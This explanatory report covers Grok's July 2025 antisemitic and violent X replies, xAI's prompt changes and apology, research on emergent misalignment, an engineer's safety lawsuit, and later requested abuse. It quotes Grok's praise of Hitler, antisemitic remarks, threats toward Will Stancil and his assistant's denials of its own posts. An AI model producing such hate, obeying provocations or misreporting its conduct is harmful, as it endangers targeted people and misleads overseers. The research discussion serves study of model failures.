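xAI made a further change late on Monday 7 July, when it updated code that fed into the @grok account. It later put the time at about 11 pm Pacific and said that the update had been live for sixteen hours. That places the end at about 3 pm Pacific, or 6 pm Eastern, on Tuesday 8 July. The timing fits the press reports. NPR noticed that text replies had stopped by Tuesday afternoon, while Engadget wrote that xAI had paused them in the evening, and both descriptions suit that hour in one American time zone or the other.

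| When (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok |
| Sunday 6 July | Grok names "Jewish executives" in a reply about Hollywood |
| Sunday 6 July, 7:01 pm Eastern | New lines appear in the public system prompt |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific (2 am Tuesday Eastern) | xAI updates the code behind the @grok account |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices the replies and starts to investigate |
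| Tuesday 8 July, about 6 pm Eastern | The sixteen hours end; Grok disowns its earlier posts |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 7 pm Eastern | The Grok account announces that it is removing posts |
| Tuesday 8 July, night | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt |
| Wednesday 9 July, evening | xAI launches Grok 4 |
| Night of Friday 11 to Saturday 12 July | xAI apologises |

xAI wrote that it had observed "undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and begun investigating immediately. If it meant the morning in California, where the working day was already well under way in the east, at least three more hours passed before it disabled the replies. Far-right users had found out by then what Grok would write. A post in which one of them asked for more of it, timed at 12:25 pm on a screenshot, had 24,600 views by the time Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’* reproduced it.

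As far as anyone could tell, the hostile answers were confined to public replies. thezvi found no reports of similar answers in private chats with Grok. Even on X, Grok did not turn every subject into propaganda. It still replied, for example, that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result.

### From a photograph to Hitler

The best-documented sequence ran through several conversations on X. It began when an account named Cindy Steinberg called the children who had died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Czopek identified it as a troll account, and a description in thezvi's post mentions stolen and AI-generated photographs. The account had drawn heavy antisemitic abuse, which Grok apparently picked up, according to a summary of Rolling Stone's reporting in Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

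On 8 July, a user showed Grok a screenshot from a TikTok video of a woman in fatigues and asked, "who is this lady?" Grok replied that she was Cindy Steinberg, tagged the troll account and called her a "radical leftist" who was celebrating the deaths of white children. Then it remarked on her surname: "Every damn time, as they say." Neo-Nazis use that phrase to suggest that Jews are behind whatever has gone wrong.

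The user had asked for a name. Grok gave the wrong one and added the politics, the race of the dead children and the remark about Jews. NPR found what appears to be the same video, posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and saw no connection between the woman and the X account. Grok had therefore attributed a troll's words to an unrelated woman. Judging by the surviving wording, this was unrequested hostility towards her and Jews.

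CBS News reported that several users asked what the remark about the surname meant. Grok called the phrase a meme but also endorsed the idea, claiming that people with names like Steinberg kept appearing in "extreme leftist activism". The question was neutral, and Grok could have just explained where the phrase comes from. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s New and Improved AI Tool Is Spouting Antisemitic Hate* quoted a further reply about the meme, in which Grok listed five other Jewish surnames, conceded that the pattern was only anecdotal, and then asked the user for an opinion.

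By then the far right was watching, and Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, posted that "incredible things are happening". Beneath his post, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question", and added that he would "spot the pattern" and act decisively.

Gizmodo and NPR took "this problem" in the user's question to mean Jews, whereas Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* took it to mean the Texas floods. Grok's reply mentioned both the floods and Steinberg before offering Hitler as the answer to "vile anti-white hate". Given where the user asked it, the question was almost certainly a provocation, but it named neither Hitler nor Jews, and Grok brought up both with very little prompting. X's counter showed about 50,000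 views of the reply before its deletion.

Another user then asked what Hitler would do and why Grok considered it the most effective course. This question was leading, since it assumed that Grok approved. Grok accepted the assumption and described the Holocaust's measures, including the camps, as effective because they were total. The user had not asked it to recommend these measures for the present day, but it ended by warning that half-hearted responses fail.

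Grok later gave conflicting accounts of the Hitler reply. Shown a screenshot, it called the line "a sarcastic jab at a troll", according to Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*. At about 6 pm Eastern it described its earlier posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism unequivocally. A language model cannot explain its earlier posts by inspecting its own past, so neither reply is evidence of what happened.

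### What users asked for and what Grok volunteered

Many of the other posts were replies to users who were plainly seeking them. One far-right user asked for more occasions when "it was them", and Grok named three people and complained about their views on race. An account with "Aryan" in its name asked about "the solution". Grok rejected mass killing but wrote that Hitler's efficiency "had its appeal", and when the user pressed on, it compared Jews to parasites. Another user asked for a joke about the Holocaust being old news, and Grok wrote one. Others persuaded Grok to write "Heil Hitler". NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. During the same hours, Grok posted abuse about the American commentator Will Stancil and the Polish and Turkish leaders, Donald Tusk and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

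The name "MechaHitler" also seems to have come from a user. thezvi's discussion suggests that someone had pressed Grok to choose between that name and an antisemitic nickname. Grok picked MechaHitler, a robot villain from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and praised its own efficiency. thezvi thought it a slight stretch to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler. But WIRED reported that Grok was using the name repeatedly by Tuesday evening. It isn't clear how many of those posts were replies to similar questions. Grok later called the name "pure satire".

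Some posts are harder to blame on users. Grok brought up Steinberg in conversations where nobody had mentioned her. It also wrote "88", neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", unprompted, although this was in the thread with the Holocaust joke, where the tone was already set. The remark about the surname is the strongest example because it followed such an ordinary question.

JNS's *Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content* describes rhymes and stereotypes that Grok posted in reply to a photograph of eight Jewish men, including the commentator Ben Shapiro and the congressman Jerry Nadler. JNS doesn't quote the user's request, so this case is among those that are hard to classify. Grok might have given the same reply whether the user asked for a caption or an insult.

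Even the posts that users steered reflect on Grok, because its answers were regularly worse than what users had asked for. It answered a question about "this problem" by naming Hitler, and a question about Hitler's methods by recommending them. Musk's later description of Grok as "too compliant" fits the requests for jokes and salutes better than it fits the incident with the photograph.

### How much of it survives

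xAI gave no figure for the number of posts in either of its statements, and reporters published examples without attempting a total. Together, WIRED, Gizmodo, The Daily Beast, Engadget, CBS News, Ars Technica, JNS and thezvi quote or describe roughly twenty distinct antisemitic replies from 6 and 8 July. The count is approximate because some outlets may have quoted different parts of one post.

The true number must be higher. *When AI goes full Nazi*, a collection of examples by the Australian Online Hate Prevention Institute, refers to large amounts of antisemitic and neo-Nazi content "in response to any related prompt". The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, briefly tested Grok itself on 8 July and found it reproducing terms that extremists often use. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on what users chose to save, but the League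 published no figures.

X deleted posts including the first Steinberg reply and the praise of Hitler, and Ars Technica reported that it had removed many of the worst ones. But a reply in which Grok joked about putting on Hitler's moustache was still live when WIRED published its article, and The Decoder could still open some offending posts after Grok had stopped answering in text. Anyone who searched X afterwards would therefore have found a milder set of posts than users saw on the day.

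The deletions also destroyed context. The Steinberg account is gone, so its posts about the floods survive only as screenshots. A screenshot of a reply often leaves out the conversation above it, which Grok would have read. Messages to Grok can also contain instructions that other people cannot see, as thezvi warned, so someone may have prompted a reply that looks volunteered. Readers may also wrongly assume that a provocateur asked for a reply when the missing question was innocent.

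The surviving examples show what Grok could write, but not how often an ordinary question led to abuse. People who save screenshots pick the most shocking replies, and no one outside xAI knows how many replies Grok posted during the sixteen hours. xAI could work out how often this happened if it kept the deleted posts.

In the days after the posts, Grok denied to users that the episode had happened, according to The Intercept (2025).

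### The shutdown and Grok 4

At about 7 pm Eastern on 8 July, the Grok account announced that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts" and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The second phrase suggests an output filter, but xAI did not explain the measure. Engadget noted that the company did not say whether anything had been checking Grok's replies for hate speech before that evening. The statement also thanked X's millions of users for helping the company see where training could be improved, though some of them had spent the day asking Grok to praise Hitler.

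For a while Grok tried to answer questions only with generated images, and then those stopped too. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the system prompt on Tuesday night. According to The Decoder, the text replies ended after that, but NPR says they ended earlier, that afternoon. NPR's order fits better with the sixteen hours that xAI reported.

On the morning of 9 July, Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced that she was stepping down. She gave no reason, and nothing public connects her departure to the posts. That evening xAI launched Grok 4, which Musk had promised would be "maximally truth-seeking". The posts had come from the previous version, Grok 3. Czopek reports that the company had planned Grok 4's release before the Hitler posts.

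### The apology

xAI's full statement appeared on the Grok account late on Friday night, and most reports date it to Saturday 12 July. It opened with an apology for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". The company blamed the update of 7 July, which it said had brought outdated instructions back into use and left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The underlying language model was not at fault, it added.

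Staff had identified three instructions as responsible through ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them changes the result. The first told Grok to speak bluntly and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply like a human, keep people engaged and not repeat the original post's content. Willison (2025) preserved this part of the statement on his website.

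According to xAI, the lines had three effects:

1. Grok sometimes ignored its "core values" in order to be engaging, and gave unethical or controversial opinions.
2. It reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.
3. It put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

xAI wrote that it had removed the outdated code and "refactored the entire system", meaning that it had reorganised the software, to prevent further abuse. It also undertook to publish the new system prompt on GitHub.

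The apology covers only the sixteen hours, but the replies about Hollywood had appeared on Sunday, the day before the update. The statement also omitted the "politically incorrect" line of 6 July from its list of causes, although the company had deleted that line on the night of the shutdown.

Grok then returned to X, where some users asked for MechaHitler back. It told one of them that xAI had fixed a bug that had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts", Engadget reported. According to The Decoder, xAI's revised prompt told Grok not to repeat an opinion merely because most people held it, but to rely on its own "knowledge and values", and to treat both the media and X users as biased. On 15 July, three days after the apology, xAI restored the prompt's instruction about politically incorrect claims, The New York Times later found.

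## Why the July posts happened: the explanations tested

In mid-July 2025, xAI restored the instruction about politically incorrect claims to Grok's prompt. Many people had blamed that line for the Hitler posts a week earlier, but there is no public record of a second episode on that scale since then. The line alone therefore looks like a poor explanation, and there are four others to weigh. xAI blamed old instructions that a code update had revived. Musk first blamed Grok's tendency to obey users too readily, and three days later he blamed the text xAI had trained it on. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had neglected safety work.

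Several of these explanations could be true at once because they concern different layers of the system. But only a change in early July can explain why the posts began then.

### The wording of the prompts

People often confuse two sets of instructions given to Grok in July. xAI deliberately added one to the chatbot's published prompt on 6 July and said the other came back by accident the following night.

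| Instructions | In force (2025) | Main wording |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompt for @grok | From May | Be "extremely skeptical"; do not defer to mainstream authority or the media |
| Lines added to the published prompt | 6 July to the night of 8 July | Assume that subjective views in the media are biased; do "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they are well substantiated |
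| Revived instructions | About 11 pm Pacific on 7 July, for sixteen hours | Be "maximally based"; be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; reflect the tone of the post; reply like a human and be engaging |
| Revised prompts | From about 11 July | Politically incorrect claims need "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims"; assume that X users are biased too; do not blindly trust the mainstream media |

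The Decoder's coverage of the apology treated the two sets of instructions as one, listing the "politically incorrect" line among the outdated instructions. xAI's own list of the lines responsible does not include it. The company did write both sets, however. It called the revived lines "deprecated", a programmer's term for something outdated that should no longer be used, so staff had presumably used them earlier.

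The revised prompts suggest what staff thought had gone wrong. Grok had defended its remark about Jewish surnames while conceding that the pattern was anecdotal, and the new wording rules out anecdotal claims. The warning about bias now covers X users as well as the media, which fits xAI's account that the bot followed extremist posts. According to The Decoder, xAI also told Grok to avoid engaging with users who seemed to be manipulating or provoking it. Staff apparently thought the "politically incorrect" line needed fixing, although the apology didn't blame it.

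Reports differ on when the line returned. The Decoder quoted it from the revised prompts in its article on the apology, but The New York Times reported that it was restored on 15 July. xAI publishes separate prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok account, so the two reports may describe different files.

### The "politically incorrect" line

The line had been in the published prompt for about 31 hours when xAI's code update went live. Reporters preserved no antisemitic replies from Monday 7 July, when the line was in force all day. Nobody was collecting such replies systematically before Tuesday, so some on Monday may have gone unnoticed. But a large number would probably have attracted attention, as they did within hours on Tuesday.

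Sunday's replies about Hollywood came before the code update and perhaps before the new prompt lines. The May prompt's instruction to distrust mainstream sources was already in force and could have produced those replies without either July change.

The best evidence of what the published prompt lines could do comes from a New York Times test, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through its API, the connection that lets other software use a model directly. They supplied the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The test comes close to an experiment because the prompt was the main thing that varied.

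One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that data linked the left to more violent incidents, the opposite of the June answer Musk had objected to. Adding a few sentences to the prompt could therefore reverse Grok's position on a factual question.

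The Times found that by 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI could influence Grok's politics with a one-sentence instruction, but it could not control which way every answer moved.

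None of this amounts to hostility towards Jews. The reporters took their questions from an opinion survey and asked them without the long, angry threads that Grok reads on X. Their results show that the published prompt changed Grok's political claims, but not whether it would have produced praise for Hitler in a hostile thread.

The line's return is the most direct test available. A slightly tightened version was in force again from mid-July, and the outburst did not resume. But by then xAI had removed the revived instructions, and on 8 July it had promised measures to block hate speech before Grok posted it. If those measures worked, they could have hidden any effect the line still had.

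Individual failures continued. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection against typhus, and French prosecutors took up the case. That reply was closer to the doubts Grok expressed about the Holocaust in May than to its many abusive posts in July.

### The revived instructions

xAI's own explanation fits the timing best. Most of the recorded abuse fell within the sixteen hours for which the company said the old instructions were active. It also fits the location, since the update fed only into the @grok account and the abuse was apparently confined to public replies. If the fault had been in the model itself, at least some people using Grok's app on 8 July should have met it.

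The content of the posts also fits this explanation. An instruction to reflect a post's tone, though harmless in a thread about gardening, is dangerous in one full of antisemites, like those who had gathered around the Steinberg account. xAI's statement quoted another revived line that told Grok to mention any news or world event related to a post. That would explain why Grok brought up the Texas floods when a user had asked only who a woman was.

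The account still has gaps. The user's question about the photograph was neutral, so the hostility must have come from material Grok retrieved, and xAI has not published that material. If the revived lines had been in use before, xAI should also explain why they did not cause a similar outburst then. They may have become dangerous only in combination with something new, such as the lines of 6 July or the far-right users urging Grok on. Or xAI may never have used them on the public account before.

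xAI staff identified the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing lines from the prompt and checking whether the output changes. This works well when a single line causes the hostile output. If either of two lines is enough to cause it, removing just one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. If the output requires both lines, removing either one stops it, and an investigator who tests only one will blame that line and miss the other. xAI did not publish its results or say whether it had kept the "politically incorrect" line in the prompt during the tests.

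A fairer test would put the same questions and threads to Grok under four prompts: with only the published line of 6 July, with only the revived lines, with both, and with neither. xAI could run this test quickly if it kept the records. Outsiders could try a rough version using the Times's method, since xAI quoted the revived lines. But they would need the version of Grok 3 in use at the time, and many of the original threads are gone.

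xAI's explanation also warrants caution because the company launched Grok 4 the day after the posts, and blaming an accident in the surrounding code protected the reputation of its models. Willison found that one of the revived lines was missing from the published prompt history, but this neither confirms nor refutes the company's account. The line may predate the prompts' publication in May, or xAI may have kept it in a part of the system that it never published.

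### "Too compliant to user prompts"

Musk's explanation of 9 July, that the chatbot was too obedient, puts most of the responsibility on users. It fits the joke and the salutes, which users asked for. But if obedience were the cause, the abuse should match what people asked for, and nobody asked for the remark about the surname or the other Nazi references that Engadget reported. An overly obedient chatbot should also give Nazi answers in private chats, where users often try to provoke it, but the reports of such answers on 8 July come from X.

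xAI's apology describes a different kind of compliance, in which Grok deferred to the whole conversation, including people other than the one who asked. Someone with an innocent question in a hostile thread could then receive a hostile answer. Musk's remark is best read as a loose description of that fault. It explains the requested hostility, and without the revived instructions it does not explain the rest.

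### Musk blames the training

On 12 July, the day most people read xAI's apology, Musk offered another explanation. He wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and MechaHitler, and that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (post reproduced in Maginative, 2025). The foundation model is the large model that a company trains on text before adding instructions and other refinements. Musk promised that the next one, V7, would be much better.

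xAI had just told the public that the underlying model was not at fault. The two statements conflict if both are answers to the question of what went wrong on 8 July. They are compatible if xAI was explaining what had changed the night before, while Musk was explaining why he could not write a prompt that gave him the politics he wanted without the extremism.

The company did accept that prompts have limits. When it changed the prompt that week to stop Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions, it noted in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. So staff treated the prompt change as a temporary fix for that fault, which they attributed to the model.

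Training alone cannot explain the July outburst, because the text Grok learned from did not change overnight. The Times's reporters also tested a business version of Grok that runs without X's editorial instructions. Its answers to the 41 questions were much more neutral, and The Decoder compared them to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence that the political slant came from xAI's prompts. It is weaker evidence about the source of the Nazi slogans, because the survey did not try to elicit them.

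xAI never specified what was included in the improvement that Musk announced on 4 July. If it included new post-training, the model itself may have changed a few days before the posts, making the comparisons above less reliable. But a change of that kind would normally have affected private chats as well.

Training does explain where the slogans came from. Of the ten texts from the Dolma corpus that Mattheis judged extremist, nine were right-wing and one left-wing, and two of the nine called explicitly for violence. None of the ten promoted jihadism, perhaps because internet platforms have worked harder to remove it. Ten texts are too few to estimate proportions, but training data drawn from much of the web probably includes plenty of neo-Nazi prose.

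On 13 July Musk complained about a different imbalance, writing that the internet held a vast quantity of left-wing nonsense and much less from the right, because the right "doesn't write very much". He may be correct about political writing in general, and the sample does not contradict him, since it covers only the extremist fringe. But the imbalance is a weak explanation for the July posts, because rival companies train on much the same text and their assistants did not start praising Hitler that week. The most likely reasons are different instructions and better post-training.

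The lack of a firm trained refusal may be the more serious weakness in Grok. An operator should be able to tell a model to be blunt, funny and sceptical of the press without it recommending concentration camps. If changing a few sentences about tone was enough to break Grok's limits, xAI had relied too much on the prompt to enforce them. Musk's remark that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem in the prompt is some evidence that it did.

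### How a small change can alter a model's character

Research on fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples, gives one account of how a model can make a jump as large as the one from an instruction to be blunt to praise of Hitler. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples had nothing to do with politics.

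The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions selected because they brought out the effect, the model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model sometimes chose leading Nazis.

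The team repeated the training with the same kind of insecure code, but this time the user asked for it for a computer security class, and the malicious answers disappeared. The difference apparently came from the motive that the examples implied. A model trained to plant hidden flaws for an unsuspecting user became more like a person who would do that, and so behaved badly in other ways too.

Another comparison is relevant to Musk's explanation that Grok was "too compliant". The researchers tested a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to accept harmful requests. It obeyed many more of them than the insecure-code model did, but was much less malicious when answering ordinary questions. Excessive obedience and a hostile character are therefore separate faults, at least in that model. Grok's joke about the Holocaust looks like excessive obedience, while its answer about the photograph looks more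 like hostility.

Later work supports the idea that models store characters and can slip from one to another. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened this pattern, and further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

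In December 2025, Betley's team published an even closer parallel, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about an unnamed person, such as a fondness for Wagner, that together matched Hitler's biography. The model took on Hitler's whole character, including his views, which were not in the data.

Research from 2026 has made the effect look stronger and more general. Betley and colleagues published their original study in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported malicious answers in up to 50% of cases for some models. The same month, Christina Lu and colleagues published *The Assistant Axis*, which mapped how three openly available models represent 275 characters. They found that the usual helpful assistant is one position among many, and that some kinds of conversation can move a model away from it without retraining.

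Not all of this applies to Grok. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so the effect should appear in every product that uses the model and last until someone retrains it. A prompt affects only the products where the company uses it, and only until the company removes it. Grok's hostile posts appeared only in public replies and did not return after the old instructions were removed, as one would expect if a prompt had caused them.

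Research on examples inside a prompt is a closer match to the July posts. In an October 2025 preprint, Nikita Afonin and colleagues placed examples of narrowly bad behaviour, such as dangerous medical advice, before unrelated questions, without changing the models' weights. With 64 examples, three leading models gave broadly malicious answers between 2% and 17% of the time, and with 256 examples the rate reached 58%. The text in a prompt can therefore shift a model's character.

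Even this match is imperfect. The examples showed the assistant itself behaving badly dozens of times, whereas Grok mostly read a smaller number of posts by other people. But once Grok had posted a few hostile replies in a thread, those replies became part of the conversation it read next.

The research suggests a plausible explanation for how the instructions led to the posts about Hitler. People online who boast that they aren't afraid to offend the politically correct often share other views as well, and some are neo-Nazis. Grok was told to write like such a person in a thread where neo-Nazis were posting, and it may have also imitated the views that often go with that attitude. Nobody outside the company has tested this on the version of Grok that wrote the posts.

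### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Weak safety work could explain why nobody caught the problem beforehand, but not why it started on 7 July. The most detailed allegation of weak safety work comes from Kim, who sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and became head of its research tools for post-training, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI.

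Kim alleges he repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that Jimmy Ba, Kim's supervisor and an xAI co-founder, rejected the safeguards he proposed. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders.

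The complaint cites the July episode as proof that Kim's warnings were right. It says he worked on a new assessment of Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the "Hitler debacle". Financial Express also quotes his allegations that Ba would "rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one" and misrepresented figures to avoid a European safety audit of a coding model.

Kim's account is one side of a lawsuit in which he is seeking damages, and his present job gives him an interest in the argument that AI companies neglect safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and neither appears to have replied publicly since. Silence during litigation is common and is not an admission. In October 2026, Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety* that a former xAI engineer had repeated the claims at a New York City Council hearing. The engineer was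 evidently Kim, so the testimony does not corroborate the lawsuit.

The published extracts also do not connect his warnings to the particular fault behind the July posts. He appears to have predicted discrimination in general, which many people outside the company could have done after the May replies. A record that he or anyone else had tested the @grok account against hostile threads, and that managers had ignored the result, would be much stronger evidence. A court case can make such documents public.

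Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, reports that Kim's lawsuit does not mainly accuse Musk. Kim alleges that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba, who left xAI in February 2026, defied him. That may be true of testing, but Musk publicly demanded that Grok become less "woke", and xAI changed its prompts after his complaints.

Independent facts give Kim's general charge some support. Less than two months after xAI promised stricter review and constant monitoring, a code update changed the account's instructions without anyone noticing the danger, and the abusive replies continued for hours after staff had seen them. Either the promised safeguards were not in place or they did not cover this kind of change. Briefly testing the updated account on a few hostile threads would very likely have exposed the fault.

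### What the evidence supports

The revived instructions were probably the immediate cause of the 8 July outburst. They would explain why it happened during those hours, why it was limited to public replies, and why it picked up the hostility around it. No other explanation accounts for all three. But the evidence that the instructions existed and were active comes only from xAI, which had reasons to prefer an explanation that made the outburst an accident.

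The line about politically incorrect claims was not enough by itself to cause the outburst, but it may have made the outburst worse and may have contributed to Sunday's replies about Hollywood. The public evidence does not show how much of the effect came from this line and how much from the revived lines, because both were in force for the whole sixteen hours. Training gave the model the vocabulary but evidently did not make its refusals firm enough to withstand the instructions. Obedience to users explains only some of the posts. Poor testing best explains how long the episode lasted, whether or not a court accepts Kim's version of events.

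It remains unknown who wrote the old instructions and why the update brought them back. Fortune could not establish on 8 July whether Musk was personally directing the changes to the prompt, and no one has established it since. These gaps matter less for judging responsibility, because xAI controlled every candidate cause except the users' provocations.

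## Abuse written at users' request: named people in 2025, religions and football disasters in 2026

Users explicitly asked for some of the hostile posts that Grok published on 8 July 2025. They wanted violent or obscene text about particular people, and Grok wrote it. Eight months later, other users asked for "vulgar" abuse of religions and football clubs, and Grok wrote that too. These two episodes are the best test of the argument that a permissive assistant merely supplies what its users choose.

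### Will Stancil

Will Stancil is a Minnesota lawyer and political commentator who ran for the state legislature in 2024 and often argues with racists on X. He was one of the first to draw attention to Grok's remarks about Jewish surnames, and hostile users began asking Grok about him the same day. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025), they asked for graphic accounts of sexual violence against him and advice on breaking into his home and hiding a body. Grok complied, and posted violent sexual fantasies about him in public replies. It also helped one user plan a break-in, according to *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site.

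Stancil counted hundreds of these posts by the end of the day. His count would be hard to check because X deleted the worst of them, though he had saved screenshots. Grok sometimes denied having written things it had just posted.

He also asked Grok in public why it was now writing what it had refused to write two days earlier. It replied that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed back the woke filters". That answer proves nothing about how xAI had changed the system, since Grok could have based it on Musk's 4 July announcement and what people were saying on X. Stancil's observation that Grok had refused two days earlier is better evidence, and the Star Tribune also reported that Grok used to refuse such requests. If that is right, similar users were making similar requests on 6 July and 8 July, and the difference was in xAI's software.

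Stancil worried less about the software than about the people prompting it. "Who cares, [Grok is] a robot," he told the newspaper. The people frightened him more, and he described a mob that grew more excited with each answer and kept trying to get something worse. Instructions for getting into a political figure's house were menacing in Minnesota that summer, whether or not anyone intended to use them. On 14 June a gunman had killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband in their home. The same man allegedly broke into a state senator's house that night and wounded him and his wife.

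Two days later Stancil was considering legal action against xAI. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1198*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, describes both antisemitic rhetoric and violent fantasies, which call for different remedies. In its promise on 8 July, which WTOP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) also reported, xAI mentioned only hate speech. A filter for hate speech alone could miss a fantasy about attacking a named man, because the fantasy may contain no slur and mention no race or religion. The company therefore also needed a rule against sexual violence and threats aimed at real people. xAI did not say whether its new measure included one.

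### Leaders in Poland and Turkey

On the same day, Grok insulted politicians in Polish, mostly the prime minister, Donald Tusk. In one post, which had more than 880,000 views before its deletion, Grok called him a traitor who had sold Poland to Germany and the European Union, and followed this with obscenities. The post presented as fact the charge that Tusk serves German interests, which the main opposition party, Law and Justice, regularly makes, according to the English-language news site Notes from Poland.

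Polskie Radio, Poland's public radio, reported that Grok also wrote that Tusk was demanding a recount after losing the 2025 presidential election. Tusk was not a candidate, but the loser came from his party, and the original Polish may have meant only that his side had lost.

The clearest request came from a user who asked Grok to retell a crisis in Tusk's marriage in the 1980s in the style of a gangster film. Tusk's wife, Małgorzata, has discussed the crisis in a book. That style calls for crude language, so the user can hardly have been surprised by what Grok wrote about Tusk. Grok also abused his wife in sexual terms. The user may have expected that too, but she holds no office, and writing about her marriage did not justify the abuse.

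Grok attacked more than one side of Polish politics. It wrote that Mateusz Morawiecki, a former Law and Justice prime minister, had got rich on EU funds along with his party. PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* also reports offensive posts about the opposition leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, and the late Pope John Paul II. The range of targets suggests crudeness on request more than a settled political bias.

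It is less certain that users asked for the crudeness every time. PAP, the Polish news agency, calls the prompts questions, while Polskie Radio calls them provocative. Someone can ask a loaded question about a prime minister without wanting obscenities, so some of the Polish posts may have gone beyond what users requested. Grok denied being biased when a user asked.

The Turkish posts raise the same doubt. Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* describes users asking Grok about political and religious figures and getting vulgar answers about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the Prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that Grok also insulted Erdoğan's late mother. That detail comes from A Haber, a pro-government Turkish channel with good reason to emphasise it. Global Voices' *Turkey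 becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites a Turkish law professor who says the 9 July court order blocked about 50 posts.

xAI responded to both countries with the same deletions, pause in replies and promised block on hate speech. Musk called Grok too compliant and "too eager to please and be manipulated", and wrote that the company was dealing with this, as Value the Markets reported in *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

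### The "vulgar" requests of March 2026

In early March 2026, X users made a game of asking Grok for "vulgar" comments about something and telling it not to hold back. Reporters and football clubs noticed the replies over the weekend of 7 and 8 March. The table shows what users asked for and what Grok wrote.

| Target | What the user asked for | What Grok supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and Hinduism | "Vulgar" comments | Profanity and racist abuse |
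| Liverpool fans | An attack that mentioned the Hillsborough and Heysel stadium disasters | The false claim that the fans caused Hillsborough, with slurs and stereotypes about the city |
| Diogo Jota, a Liverpool player who had died in a car crash with his brother the summer before | Mockery of him | Mockery of his death |
| Manchester United | A vulgar attack on the club | Abuse that drew on the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, eight of them players |
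| Rangers | A vulgar attack, requested by an account with the branding of their Glasgow rivals, Celtic | Blame on the club for the 1971 disaster at its Ibrox stadium |

Sky News gives the fullest account in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, based on its analysis of Grok's public replies. Vurley (2026), in *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'*, and TechRadar, in *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts*, give more details of the requests.

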